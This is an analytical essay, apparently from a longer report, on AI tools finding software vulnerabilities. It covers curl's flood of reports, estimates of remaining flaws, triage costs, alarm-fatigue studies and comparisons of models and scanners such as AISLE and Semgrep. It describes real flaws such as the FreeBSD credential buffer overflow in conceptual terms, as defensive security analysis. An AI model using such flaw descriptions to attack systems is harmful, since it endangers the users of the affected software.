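Luna Tong of Anthropic found the flaw with OSS Scanner before the service opened to outside projects, and reported it on 15 September. The flaw was already there during the May scan, which also used an Anthropic model. The search had changed since then, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the different result was due to the model, the harness or the effort.

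Comparing one scan with everything found since is partly unfair, because many people using many tools produced the later findings over half a year. Each of their searches may also have had low recall. The tools that curl used before May, including AISLE's, had missed these flaws too, though by the summer AISLE's had found six of the 18 vulnerabilities on the first list. So Stenberg may be right that Mythos was not notably better than its predecessors. The later discoveries undermine only the inference that curl had little left to find, which Stenberg did not make. He wrote in the same post that these were "absolutely not the last bugs".

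### Checking the estimates against curl

The methods for estimating remaining flaws would have given poor estimates for curl. A vulnerability density taken from another project, under different counting rules, is a poor prior. Ozment and Schechter counted 6.6 reported vulnerabilities per million lines in OpenBSD. At that density, curl's 178,000 lines would contain about one vulnerability, yet version 8.20.0 had at least 46. Some of the gap comes from the counting rules, since Ozment and Schechter treated closely related flaws as one and the curl project assigns CVEs to many minor ones.

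The falling-count method would have failed as well. Curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities in its June release and nine in its September release, according to Stenberg. The formula gives an original total of 36, with nine left. Six weeks later, curl published another 24, according to *Daniel's week* of 16 October 2026. At least 19 of those were apparently already in version 8.20.0. The September count was low partly because curl had accepted no vulnerability reports in July, but the formula attributes the whole drop to there being fewer flaws left to find.

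The newest release always looks safest by this kind of count. In mid-November, curl's table showed no vulnerabilities in version 8.23.0, the October release. But two days after that release, Stenberg had five newly confirmed vulnerabilities to work on, which curl had not yet published.

Older releases in the same table are more informative. Maintainers fix the flaws they know about before a release, so nearly every vulnerability listed for an old version was found after its release. Version 8.0.0 has 60 and version 7.50.0 has 104. Each version contained at least that many when it was new, and these counts would have given a tester a far better prior than OpenBSD's density. The counts keep rising as people search the shared old code, so they would have been lower in May.

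The 46 known flaws can also be used to estimate curl's base rate. At an average of 40 lines per function, the code has about 4,450 functions. If each flaw is in a different function, about 1 per cent of functions were vulnerable, which matches the first target in the earlier worked example. At the base rate of the second target, which had years of repairs, curl would have had only about two vulnerabilities. A shortage of vulnerabilities therefore can't explain why the May scan found so few.

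The total, however, depends on what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg complains that AI tools try nearly endless combinations of options that no real program would use, and report every oddity as a vulnerability. Curl has begun to reject more of these reports, so a count under its current rules would probably be lower than 46. Only one of the 46 was rated high severity, so an estimate limited to serious flaws would have made curl look much closer to having none left.

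### Hardened against which search

The Mythos report attributed the lack of memory errors among its findings to the size limits that curl's developers had put on buffers, server responses and the numbers that curl reads from its input. These limits mainly prevent a program from reading or writing past the end of a block of memory. They don't stop it from using or freeing memory that it has already released, which is what happens in six of the seven memory errors in the table.

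Fuzzing had left a similar gap. According to curl's advisory on CVE-2026-10536, an address sanitizer reports the error as soon as it happens. Curl's fuzzers had presumably never triggered it, since that requires a program to use a rarely chosen HTTP/2 option, reset the transfer and then close it. Curl's advisory on CVE-2026-18924 (2026) describes another flaw that affects only programs that use curl as a library, not the command-line tool. Stenberg had observed in his bug-bounty review that successful researchers often ran their own fuzzers on code that curl's fuzzers had tested less.

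Most of the 2026 vulnerabilities would not have caused a crash. By Stenberg's count, a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81. Many of the others made curl send a password to the wrong server, reuse the wrong connection or skip an identity check. Curl's vulnerability data for October includes a flaw dating from version 7.15.0 that let a malicious server turn a download into an upload, so that curl sent out data left over from an earlier request. An ordinary fuzzer would miss this flaw because the transfer finishes normally.

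The May scan's method may also have limited what it found. It looked for variants of curl's past vulnerabilities, which favours the kinds of flaw that people had already found. The report stated in advance that a flaw in the most heavily used code was unlikely, which may have led the model to search there less carefully. The HTTP/2 upload flaw appears only when several parts of curl act in a particular order, which is hard to see when copies of the model each read separate files.

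Calling a target "hardened" is therefore incomplete without saying which kind of search it is hardened against. In May, curl was well defended against oversized inputs and had few flaws left that its own fuzzers could reach. It was much less hardened against searches that followed a transfer from start to finish or checked which password belonged to which server. A tester can record which searches have covered each kind of flaw, and keep a wide estimate of how many remain for any kind that nobody has searched for properly.

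The lower a search's recall, the less a low yield should reduce the estimate. One accepted vulnerability suggests about two in total if the scan catches half of them, but about 50 if it catches 2 per cent. Nobody measured the May scan's recall beforehand. Running the same model and harness on an older version of curl, whose flaws people had since discovered, would have given a rough figure, though it would probably have been too high if the model's training data described those flaws.

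## Counting the cost to the people who read the reports

Someone has to read a search's reports and decide which ones are right before anyone can repair the flaws it finds. The average number of reports a maintainer reads for each confirmed flaw is one divided by the precision, which is the fraction of reports that are right. If each report takes two hours to read, a maintainer spends four hours per confirmed flaw at 50% precision and 40 hours at 5%.

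| Precision | Reports read per confirmed flaw | Hours of triage per flaw | Hours spent on wrong reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 18 |
| 1% | 100 | 200 | 198 |

These figures are for a single flaw. A project's total triage time is the number of reports multiplied by the time each one takes, so a project that receives 30 reports a month and spends two hours on each needs 60 hours for triage at any precision. Someone also has to write a fix and a public advisory for each confirmed flaw. If that takes ten hours a flaw, the monthly total is 63 hours at 1 per cent precision, 90 at 10 per cent and 210 at 50 per cent. At a fixed volume of reports, higher precision increases the total work, but much less of it is wasted.

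Two hours is towards the low end for curl. According to *Death by a thousand slops*, three or four of the security team's seven members each spent 30 minutes to three hours on every report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 person-hours. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could take up all the time a volunteer had for the project that week.

Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that curl was receiving more than one report a day by late spring 2026. The table below uses the 2025 triage times for both periods, along with the confirmation rates given earlier.

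| | First half of 2025 | Late spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | About 2 | At least 7 |
| Confirmed as vulnerabilities | About 5% | 15 to 16% |
| Person-hours of triage per week | 3 to 24 | 10 to 84 |
| Person-hours of triage per confirmed vulnerability | 30 to 240 | 10 to 80 |

The number of reports triaged per vulnerability fell by about two-thirds, while the number received each week more than tripled. Compared with 2025 as a whole, the weekly rate only doubled, according to Stenberg. The time needed per report may also have changed, because the newer reports are longer but usually include a reproducer.

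### What research on alarms found

Low precision may also do harm beyond the hours spent reading reports. People who hear many false alarms may begin to ignore the true ones, a problem that hospitals call alarm fatigue.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. The monitors produced about 187 audible alarms per bed each day. Experts checked 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms and judged 89 per cent to be false. These figures don't measure how the nurses reacted.

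For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. In intensive care, 87 per cent of the alarms needed no action, compared with 99 per cent on an ordinary ward. The more of these nonactionable alarms a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. This is only a correlation, and while the nurses may have trusted the alarms less, they may also have been busier or have already known that the patient was fine.

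An alarm can be correct and still need no action. A monitor may correctly detect that a child's heart rate has risen for a few seconds because the child is moving. The closest equivalent in software is a real but harmless bug, such as most of the 36 that curl's maintainers classed as "just bugs" in November.

Prescribing software and patient records also interrupt doctors with alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, analysed the records of 112 primary-care clinicians. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in the same visit, and a further 10 per cent less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. But their responsiveness to a newly introduced reminder did not decline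 over time. The results fit overload and repetition better than a gradual loss of trust, though this study too was observational.

Laboratory experiments can separate reliability from workload, because the experimenter sets both. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton exposed students to alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time while they worked on a task. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. Someone who did this with vulnerability reports at 10 per cent precision, and could not tell good reports from bad, would ignore nine in ten real flaws.

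Maintainers can tell true reports from false ones to some extent, because a report contains an argument and often a test, whereas an alarm is only a sound. Professionals who have other evidence don't always start ignoring true alarms when many are false. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect among air traffic controllers in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*. Just under half of the alerts about possible collisions were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones. They could see the aircraft on their screens and judge for themselves.

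Security-operations staff, who watch a company's network for attacks, have the job closest to a maintainer's. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 of them and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*. The staff complained of very large numbers of false alarms, but attributed most of them to what the paper calls benign triggers. These are events that the software detected correctly but that had a legitimate explanation, which only someone who knew the organisation could supply. Interviews can't establish how often this happens or whether it makes anyone miss an attack, but these suggest that better detection alone would not remove most of the alarms.

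Experiments provide good evidence that people respond less often to unreliable alarms, but the field evidence is weaker and mixed. None of these studies tested software maintainers.

### How many wrong reports developers accept

Companies that make static analysis tools have had to decide how many wrong warnings their users will put up with. The makers of Coverity, a widely used tool, considered it definitely bad if more than 30 per cent of warnings were wrong, and aimed for less than 20 per cent (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010, *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*). They preferred giving fewer false warnings to finding more bugs. A reader looked up their article during a discussion of AI code review on LWN, a Linux news site, after mb (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, asked what limit they had recommended.

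Bessey and colleagues based these limits on years of selling the tool, not on an experiment. They noticed that the first few warnings mattered most, because customers who saw obvious mistakes among them gave up on the tool. They also reported that users who distrusted the tool dismissed complicated real bugs as false, which lowered their trust further. If this also happens with vulnerability reports, a project's verdicts would understate the precision of a source it has stopped trusting.

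Google set a stricter limit but defined a false positive differently. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, count a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer who sees it takes no positive action. This includes correct warnings that developers ignore and excludes wrong ones that lead them to tidy the code. Developers can click a button to mark a warning as not useful, and Google expects fewer than 10 per cent of the warnings shown in code review to be effective false positives.

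Whether the batch of 45 reports that curl received in November 2026 would pass depends on the definition used. If only vulnerabilities count as correct, 89 per cent of the reports were wrong, almost three times Coverity's upper limit. By Google's definition, only the four rejected reports were wrong, provided that the maintainers eventually act on all the others. That is 9 per cent, just inside the limit. The maintainers had not yet addressed eleven of the bugs when Stenberg wrote about the batch. If they never do, the rate will be 33 per cent.

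These limits were designed for tools that developers can switch off. A maintainer who stops reading security reports may leave users exposed to an attack, so it can be reasonable to keep reading at a precision that would be too low for a static analyser. If finding a vulnerability is worth 40 hours of work to a project and each report takes two hours to check, reading reports is worthwhile down to a precision of 5 per cent. The minimum precision would be much higher for flaws that hardly matter.

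### When most of the reports were wrong

Curl's experience in 2025 resembles the classic problem of false alarms. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk that Stenberg gave at FOSDEM in February 2026. One of his examples was a May 2025 report of an attack through HTTP/3, which came with a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a program for inspecting other programs as they run. The function named in the report did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was invented. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it.

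The project tried several ways to discourage such reports:

- It required reporters to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four did so honestly, and then people stopped admitting it.
- It banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day.
- It shamed them in public, which helped a little.
- HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowered the reputation of people whose reports curl rejected. That meant little to someone with a new account.

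Stenberg also considered charging a refundable fee for each report but thought it too hostile for an open project. Since curl paid between $500 and $10,000 for a confirmed vulnerability, he suspected that most of these reporters wanted the money. The project ended its bounty in January 2026.

It's hard to say how much ending the bounty achieved. On 4 February, Stenberg said that early data suggested it might make little difference. A few weeks later he said that reports had fallen substantially, but curl had also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and some reporters may not have known where to go. After curl returned to HackerOne in March, reports came in faster than ever, and by then most were competent. An audience member at FOSDEM said that a project with no bounty had seen a 600 per cent increase in reports, so money cannot have been the only cause. Better AI models probably did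 more than the end of the bounty to make fabricated reports disappear.

### When most of the reports were right

Wrong reports do not seem to have been the main source of strain on curl's maintainers. Fabricated reports had almost disappeared by spring 2026, yet Stenberg described a pressure that the project had never experienced before. He normally worked about 50 hours a week on curl, but he was now working more than ever, and his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

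Correct reports caused much of this work. For each one, Stenberg had to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch and find out when the flaw had entered the code. He then wrote an advisory and discussed it all with the reporter and the rest of the team. About a month before the June release, twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were already waiting for it, a record for the project.

People from more than 25 other projects, including git, Wireshark and Django, said in an informal poll by Stenberg in April that they were seeing the same change. Two projects published their own counts.

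| Project | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, private security list | 2 to 3 reports a week around 2024, then about 10 a week | 5 to 10 a day |
| CPython, reports through GitHub | 41 in all of 2025 | 175 by the middle of the year |

Willison (2026) quotes the kernel figures from Willy Tarreau, who helps run the list. He says that when the list received about ten reports a week, the increase was all AI slop. In 2026, he says, most reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them.

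The figures for CPython, the main implementation of the Python language, are from hugovk (2026), in *Security*. They somewhat overstate the rise, because the project had recently begun to steer reporters from email to GitHub. But email discussions also rose, from about 15 a month in 2023 to 2025 to about 50 in 2026. The security team closed many of the reports as ordinary bugs, and many others as neither security problems nor bugs, so Python still had a problem with the precision of reports as well as their volume.

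A few reports can overload a small project. Nick Wellnhofer was the unpaid maintainer of libxml2, a library that Apple, Google and Microsoft use to read XML files, and in May 2025 he was spending several hours a week on security issues. Brockmeier (2025), in *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy*, recounts that a researcher at a security company opened three security issues in one day. One concerned a bug that could crash a program, and the researcher asked for a CVE number and the date of a patch. Wellnhofer said he had fixed about 100 similar bugs and did not consider them critical. The bugs were real, so a stricter check of whether they existed would not have helped him.

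Wellnhofer announced that he would no longer keep security reports secret and would publish them as soon as they arrived. Maintainers would fix the flaws when they had time, without a deadline. Another developer, Michael Catanzaro, worried that attackers would use the published flaws. Wellnhofer thought companies that earned billions with his library's help should pay for its upkeep or stop using it.

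Some reports are correct but describe bugs the maintainers already know about. Tarreau said the kernel team was seeing duplicates every day, which had never happened before, because people using similar tools were finding the same bugs. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, called the security list "almost entirely unmanageable". LWN's *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4* quotes his complaint that people spent all their time forwarding reports or explaining that someone had fixed the bug weeks before.

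### Whether false alarms explain the strain

Curl's record suggests that the team faced two different problems, one after the other. In 2025 it spent most of its time on reports that were wrong. In 2026 it spent more time overall, and a much larger share of that time went to reports that led to a fix. Ancker and colleagues' distinction between overload and loss of trust fits this better than the story of the boy who cried wolf.

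The project then refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg wrote that within days every maintainer felt relieved. They went on holiday, reviewed neglected contributions and worked on features again. He called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. It stopped both right and wrong reports, so the pause alone is not enough to tell which kind had weighed on people more. But most of the reports it stopped would probably have been competent, since most of those that arrived before it were.

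The pause postponed some of the work, which helps explain why curl fixed so few vulnerabilities in September and so many in October. Stenberg said reports to other security teams he belongs to barely slowed in July. He did not know whether attackers had taken advantage of the pause, but said he would be surprised if they had.

Alarm fatigue in the strict sense means that people miss true alarms, and nobody has measured whether this happened at curl. The higher bar that curl now sets for a vulnerability could be a symptom of fatigue, though Stenberg presents it as a deliberate choice. After curl rejected one report, the reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that runs much of the CVE system. MITRE agreed with curl in June 2026, but a single case proves little. Because curl publishes rejected reports as well as accepted ones, researchers could ask independent judges to reassess a random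 sample from quiet and busy months. If the maintainers had wrongly rejected more reports in the busy months, that would be evidence of fatigue.

### Which remedies help with which problem

Wrong reports, real but harmless bugs, duplicates and serious flaws all take up the same people's time, but they call for different remedies.

| Remedy | Effect on wrong reports | Effect on a flood of correct ones |
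|---|---|---|
| Reproducer | Removes many | Makes each one quicker to check |
| Comparison with the project's threat model | Removes bugs mislabelled as vulnerabilities | Leaves serious flaws for the security team |
| Rate limit or pause | Reduces them only by reducing all reports | Spreads out or delays the work |
| Public handling | Lets outsiders help reject them | Shares the work and may reduce duplicates |
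| Tested patch | Little | Shortens the repair |
| Funded triage | Pays for the time they take | Pays for the time they take |

Reproducers are the main defence against fabrication. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* page requires one in every report and tells people who use AI tools to test it thoroughly. According to the page, a bug that nobody can reproduce is by definition not a security bug. That rule saves time but goes too far, because even good AI systems fail to build reproducers for many real flaws.

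Writing a reproducer used to take skill and effort, which also limited the number of reports. Stenberg says it now takes "just a prompt or two". All 45 reports in curl's November batch had reproducers, and 41 of them gave the maintainers something to fix.

A threat model helps with bugs that are real but harmless. The kernel's developers say that most reports to their security team are ordinary bugs, sent by people who don't know what the kernel is meant to protect against. Python's *Security policy* requires reporters to check each finding against the project's threat models before submitting it. People who repeatedly ignore the policy face a ban, even if their reports are technically right. Banning careless reporters is less risky than it used to be because, as William Woodruff points out in a
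 quote from fellow maintainer Valsorda's *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), someone else's AI model will soon find the same flaw and describe it better.

Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, argues more broadly that projects owed reporters a prompt answer because their discoveries were rare and the reporters kept them secret. Now that maintainers and attackers can run the same models, he says, the hard part is deciding which findings are real, and an unknown reporter can't help much with that. He had recently argued that curl's July pause went too far, but he could no longer argue that answering reports was the best way to protect users. His argument is weakest for very serious flaws, and he accepts that projects still need a way to pick those out quickly.

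Rate limits deal with volume directly. curl listed limits on how often a person could submit among the features it wanted when choosing a platform for its reports. A guide for reporters, which Stenberg published on the same blog as *Scrutinize our assessments*, suggests that anyone with several findings should ask the project how to send them, and perhaps space them out. He entered the November batch in the public tracker over several days to soften the effect on the team. Spacing out reports helps people plan but doesn't reduce the total work.

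Public handling spreads the work over more people. Since 26 October 2026, curl has required reporters to submit flaws of low or medium severity as public issues, which should cover more than 90 per cent of submissions. Stenberg concedes that each report will take as much work as before and that attackers will learn of minor flaws slightly earlier, but he hopes that outsiders will help to assess reports and check fixes. The kernel developers go further and tell reporters to treat every bug found with AI as public, but not to publish the reproducer. They reason that several people usually find such a bug at about the same time, often on the same day, so keeping it secret offers little protection. A public list also lets reporters see whether somebody else has already reported a bug.

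The curl project considered ignoring low-severity flaws but found that it could not. If it declines to issue a CVE record for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and another organisation can issue one. Even an appeal that fails takes up time. MITRE decided one appeal in curl's favour, over a flaw that would have affected only people who used a host name that the internet's naming system does not allow. During that appeal, MITRE asked the project for its reasons in February, May and June, and received much the same answer each time.

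Patches can reduce the repair work that follows triage, and that work grows as precision improves. In the earlier example of 30 reports a month at 50 per cent precision, repairs took 150 of the 210 hours. If a good patch halved the repair time, the project would save 75 hours, more than the 60 it spent on triage. At 1 per cent precision, the same patches would save only 1.5 hours. In February, Stenberg said that AI-written patches were never good. By November, some patches from Anthropic's scanner were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix.

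Funding is the only remedy in the table that adds working hours, so it helps with every kind of report. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project for open-source security, pays for a full-time security developer at the Python Software Foundation. He has helped write Python's security policy and set up a process for recruiting people to its response team. The Python Software Foundation's *Join the Python Security Response Team* (2026) announced the team's first new member since 2023 who was not a release manager.

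Few of the companies that depend on open-source software pay for this work. Libxml2 had received about $11,000 in total by June 2025, most of it from Google. Curl's paying customers kept full support during the July pause, so other companies worried about a month without security fixes had a reason to sign up, but none did.

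## Comparing models on targets of different difficulty

A maintainer deciding whose reports to read, or a company choosing a scanner, wants to know which model finds more flaws. The answer depends on which flaws the test includes, because two models can look almost equal on one target and very different on another.

Exam designers handle the same problem with item-response theory, which gives each candidate an ability and each question a difficulty. In the simplest version, only the difference between the two matters:

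chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a flaw's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. The table compares a model of ability 1 with one of ability 3.

| Difficulty of the flaw | Ability 1 | Ability 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 95% | 22 points |
| 2 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| 6 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 4 points |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, so the stronger model's odds of success are always 7.4 times the weaker model's. But the gap between their success rates in percentage points shrinks when both models nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. Many of the flaws left in a mature target belong near the bottom of the table. If each model makes eight independent attempts at a flaw of difficulty 6, there is a 64 per cent chance that neither finds it, and a tester might conclude that the models are equally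 good.

For *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026), Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, ran five models five times each on a web application with 27 known flaws of one kind. Each flaw let a logged-in user reach somebody else's records by changing an identifier. All five models found the same four flaws and missed the same 19. They differed only on the other four, of which Kimi K2.7 found three, GLM-5.2 two, MiniMax M3 one, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 none.

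Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reports F1 scores between 20 and 39 per cent for the same models across four test applications. On the hardest application, which Semgrep had picked for its difficulty, a single scan caught between 14 and 16 per cent of the flaws, whichever model ran it. F1 also reflects precision, so the two ranges are not strictly comparable, but the formula does predict a narrower range for hard flaws.

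The formula assumes that a flaw is equally difficult for every model. Semgrep found that the models caught every flaw in the code for downloading files but missed flaws with the same structure in the code for documents, prompts and tools. It suspects the reason is that file downloads are the standard example in tutorials. If so, difficulty depends partly on a model's training data, and which of two flaws is harder may vary from model to model.

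### AISLE's test of isolated code

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Within days, Stanislav Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much cheaper models could recognise the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, whose product competes with Anthropic's.

His main example was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One function rebuilds the header of a network request in a 128-byte block of memory. The fixed fields take up 32 bytes, which leaves 96. The function then copies in a credential of up to 400 bytes without checking that it fits, so an attacker can overwrite the memory beyond the block and take control of the machine.

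AISLE gave eight models this function without the surrounding code. It also told them that the function handled credentials from the network and that the sender set the length. Each model answered a single question without tools, and all eight found the flaw. Six of the eight had openly published weights, and the smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

AISLE also tested the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which is much subtler. An attacker picks a sequence number so large that a comparison overflows and two contradictory conditions both hold, which crashes the system. The prompt told the models to consider how those comparisons behave when sequence numbers wrap round, which is the core of the flaw. Even so, only one of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole chain of steps. Qwen3 32B declared the code robust.

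The FreeBSD result alone is not enough to rank the models, because they all succeeded. It also doesn't distinguish a model that understands the flaw from one that calls everything vulnerable. After publication, a reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the models the patched function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both the vulnerable and patched versions.

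| Model | Flagged the vulnerable version | Flagged the patched twin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| **All six** | **18 of 18** | **12 of 18** |

A seventh model, Gemma 4 31B, had one run on the patched version and also flagged it. The usual argument was that a negative length could pass the new check, but FreeBSD stores the length as a number that can't be negative.

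Together, the six models had a recall of 100 per cent and a false-positive rate of 67 per cent. This gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so a report from one of them hardly changed the odds that the function was vulnerable. GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes, but it had only three runs, so its true false-positive rate on this function could still be as high as 63 per cent.

Models can sometimes tell a patched twin from the vulnerable original. In Semgrep's test of the 27 flaws, all five models stopped reporting a flaw once Semgrep had repaired it. Those models were newer, worked as agents with access to the whole application, and were tested only on repairs to flaws they had already found, mostly textbook ones.

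Fort argues that finding vulnerabilities involves separate jobs, including choosing which code to examine, spotting the flaw and checking the report. If cheap models can spot a flaw when given the right code, a company can run them over all the code and rely on the surrounding system to discard their mistakes. He concludes that a firm's advantage lies in "the system, not the model", and he takes the false alarms on patched code as further evidence that the system is essential. But this test didn't include such a system, so it couldn't show that one would work.

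### Putting the search back

The main objection is that AISLE had already done the hardest part by isolating the function. *Dissecting Mythos, The $0 Security Stack, GitHub Action Red Team Framework*, an issue of the security newsletter tl;dr sec, called the post "highly misleading from an experimental design point of view". It said that the models did not have to search and that the prompts fitted the particular flaws. Fort had acknowledged some of this in the post, describing the results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a full scan.

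A full search also produces far more false reports. FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the system, has about 7.5 million lines of code. At 40 lines per function, that is nearly 190,000 functions. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent would produce about 1,900 false reports.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models on the same two flaws at wider scope. Each model had eight attempts at each flaw with the whole file and eight more with only the vulnerable function. The models were asked to find the vulnerability but were not given a description of it. The table shows how many attempts earned at least partial credit.

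| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function alone | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1 | 7 | 0 | up to 4 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 8 | 8 | 1 | 7 |

Semgrep's tallies for DeepSeek on the isolated FreeBSD function disagree, so the figure given there is a maximum, but the general pattern is clear. When given whole files, the models mentioned the right function in 21 of 80 attempts and named it as the main finding in only three of those. When given the function alone, they earned some credit in about 65 of 80 attempts. Narrowing the scope made the same flaw much easier to find, so the difficulty in the formula depends on the whole task, not just the flaw.

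Semgrep's headline claim that no model found either flaw without "extremely revealing hints" is true only under its strictest scoring, which required the models to describe specific details of each flaw. A maintainer would still benefit from a report that ranked the right function second on a short list. But partial credit is easy to earn when the model sees only one function, because there is no other function to name. Gemini earned all eight of its FreeBSD credits by naming the function without explaining the flaw.

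These results also contradict the idea of a single scale of difficulty. With whole files, Claude succeeded on the FreeBSD flaw in seven attempts to Qwen's one, but Qwen succeeded on the OpenBSD flaw in eight attempts to Claude's none. The formula cannot produce both results, whatever the two models' abilities, because it gives the abler model a better chance on every flaw. MatterSec Labs found similar differences on a benchmark of 203 vulnerable samples and 203 patched ones, where six different models each led in at least one category of flaw. An average score across categories can therefore favour whichever model is good at the benchmark's most common kinds of flaw.

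Vidoc Security, another security company, gave models more code than one function but less than a whole file. It split files into chunks and had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 review each one. Both models reproduced the FreeBSD flaw, and Claude also reproduced the OpenBSD flaw, which it had missed in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts.

### AISLE's replies

In *System Over Model*, Fort answered the objection by publishing nano-analyzer, a simple scanner that sends every file in a project to a cheap model. The scanner asks the model to summarise the file's inputs and memory buffers in one request and to look for flaws in another. Several rounds of review then produce votes on each finding. Fort ran six models three times each on the complete 1,653-line FreeBSD file and three times each on the patched version.

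With the scanner, the models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in one of 18 runs on the patched file. The likelihood ratio rose from 1.5 to 13. Some of that rise could come from the change of models, but the three models that took part in both tests also raised fewer false alarms, down from four in nine runs to one in nine. Their detections fell too, from nine in nine runs to six in nine. The scanner probably made them more selective but lowered their recall.

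The test was easier than a real search in two ways. A run on the patched file counted as correct if it did not report this flaw, no matter how many other false reports it made. The newsletter also quotes the security researcher Sean Heelan as saying that the scanner's prompt included an example of the same mistake, copying data into a fixed-size block without checking its length.

AISLE also scanned FreeBSD's entire kernel, about 35,000 files, with one of OpenAI's smallest models. This and all the other experiments cost under $100. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, and AISLE examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked. "A number" were real, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed and a possible 26-year-old memory error. Fort does not say how many of the examined findings were wrong, so the scan's precision is unknown.

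An outside test gives a better idea of how many reports are false. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes running AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open models small enough for a home computer. Gemma 4 31B produced 30 findings that passed review. The blogger, who sells training in this kind of work, read all 30 and found one real defect, which was not the flaw from Anthropic's announcement. GPT-OSS-20b produced 21, none of which was that flaw.

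Both misses were partly bad luck. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 later scans of the file, and GPT-OSS-20b kept it in 11 of 14 repeated reviews. The false reports were a more lasting problem. The blogger added a stage that checked whether an attacker could reach the suspected code, which cut Gemma's 30 findings to five and kept the known flaw whenever the blogger supplied it. The blogger does not report whether the one real defect among the 30 was among the five.

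Other evidence also suggests that the system matters a great deal. Li and colleagues, academics who do not sell a scanner, ran GPT-5.4 in two tools. Codex, a general coding agent, found 66 of 110 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, while RepoAudit, a specialised detector, found two. A purpose-built system can evidently limit a good model. RepoAudit used a fixed list of common memory functions and missed those that each project had written itself.

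Thorough coverage can matter more than a strong model. PentesterLab (2026) reports that Eddie Zhang tested models on an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a network-management program. Leading models found it inconsistently, but a local model found it every time with a simple harness that worked through the files one by one. Semgrep's scanner missed the flaw. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) also points to gaps in coverage, estimating that models working alone miss up to 90 per cent of an application's endpoints, the places where it accepts requests.

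However, when AISLE kept its system fixed and chose a harder flaw, the models' results differed again. On a flaw in OpenSSL, GPT-5.4 succeeded in all three runs, while its two smaller versions each succeeded in one of three. Fort acknowledges that the simple scanner would probably miss most of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities AISLE found with its full system.

Whether the system matters more than the model depends on how much the systems in a test vary and how much the models do. AISLE and Semgrep disagree about the April test, but both sell systems built around other companies' models, so both benefit if buyers think the system matters most. The Next Web reports AISLE's claim that its product is about ten times as cost-efficient as models like Mythos. Anthropic sells the models, so it benefits if buyers think the model matters most.

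### How a dataset fixes the answer

The makeup of a dataset can determine some results before any model runs. On the all-vulnerable test set in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, a program that always answered "vulnerable" would have had perfect precision and recall and beaten all four models in the study.

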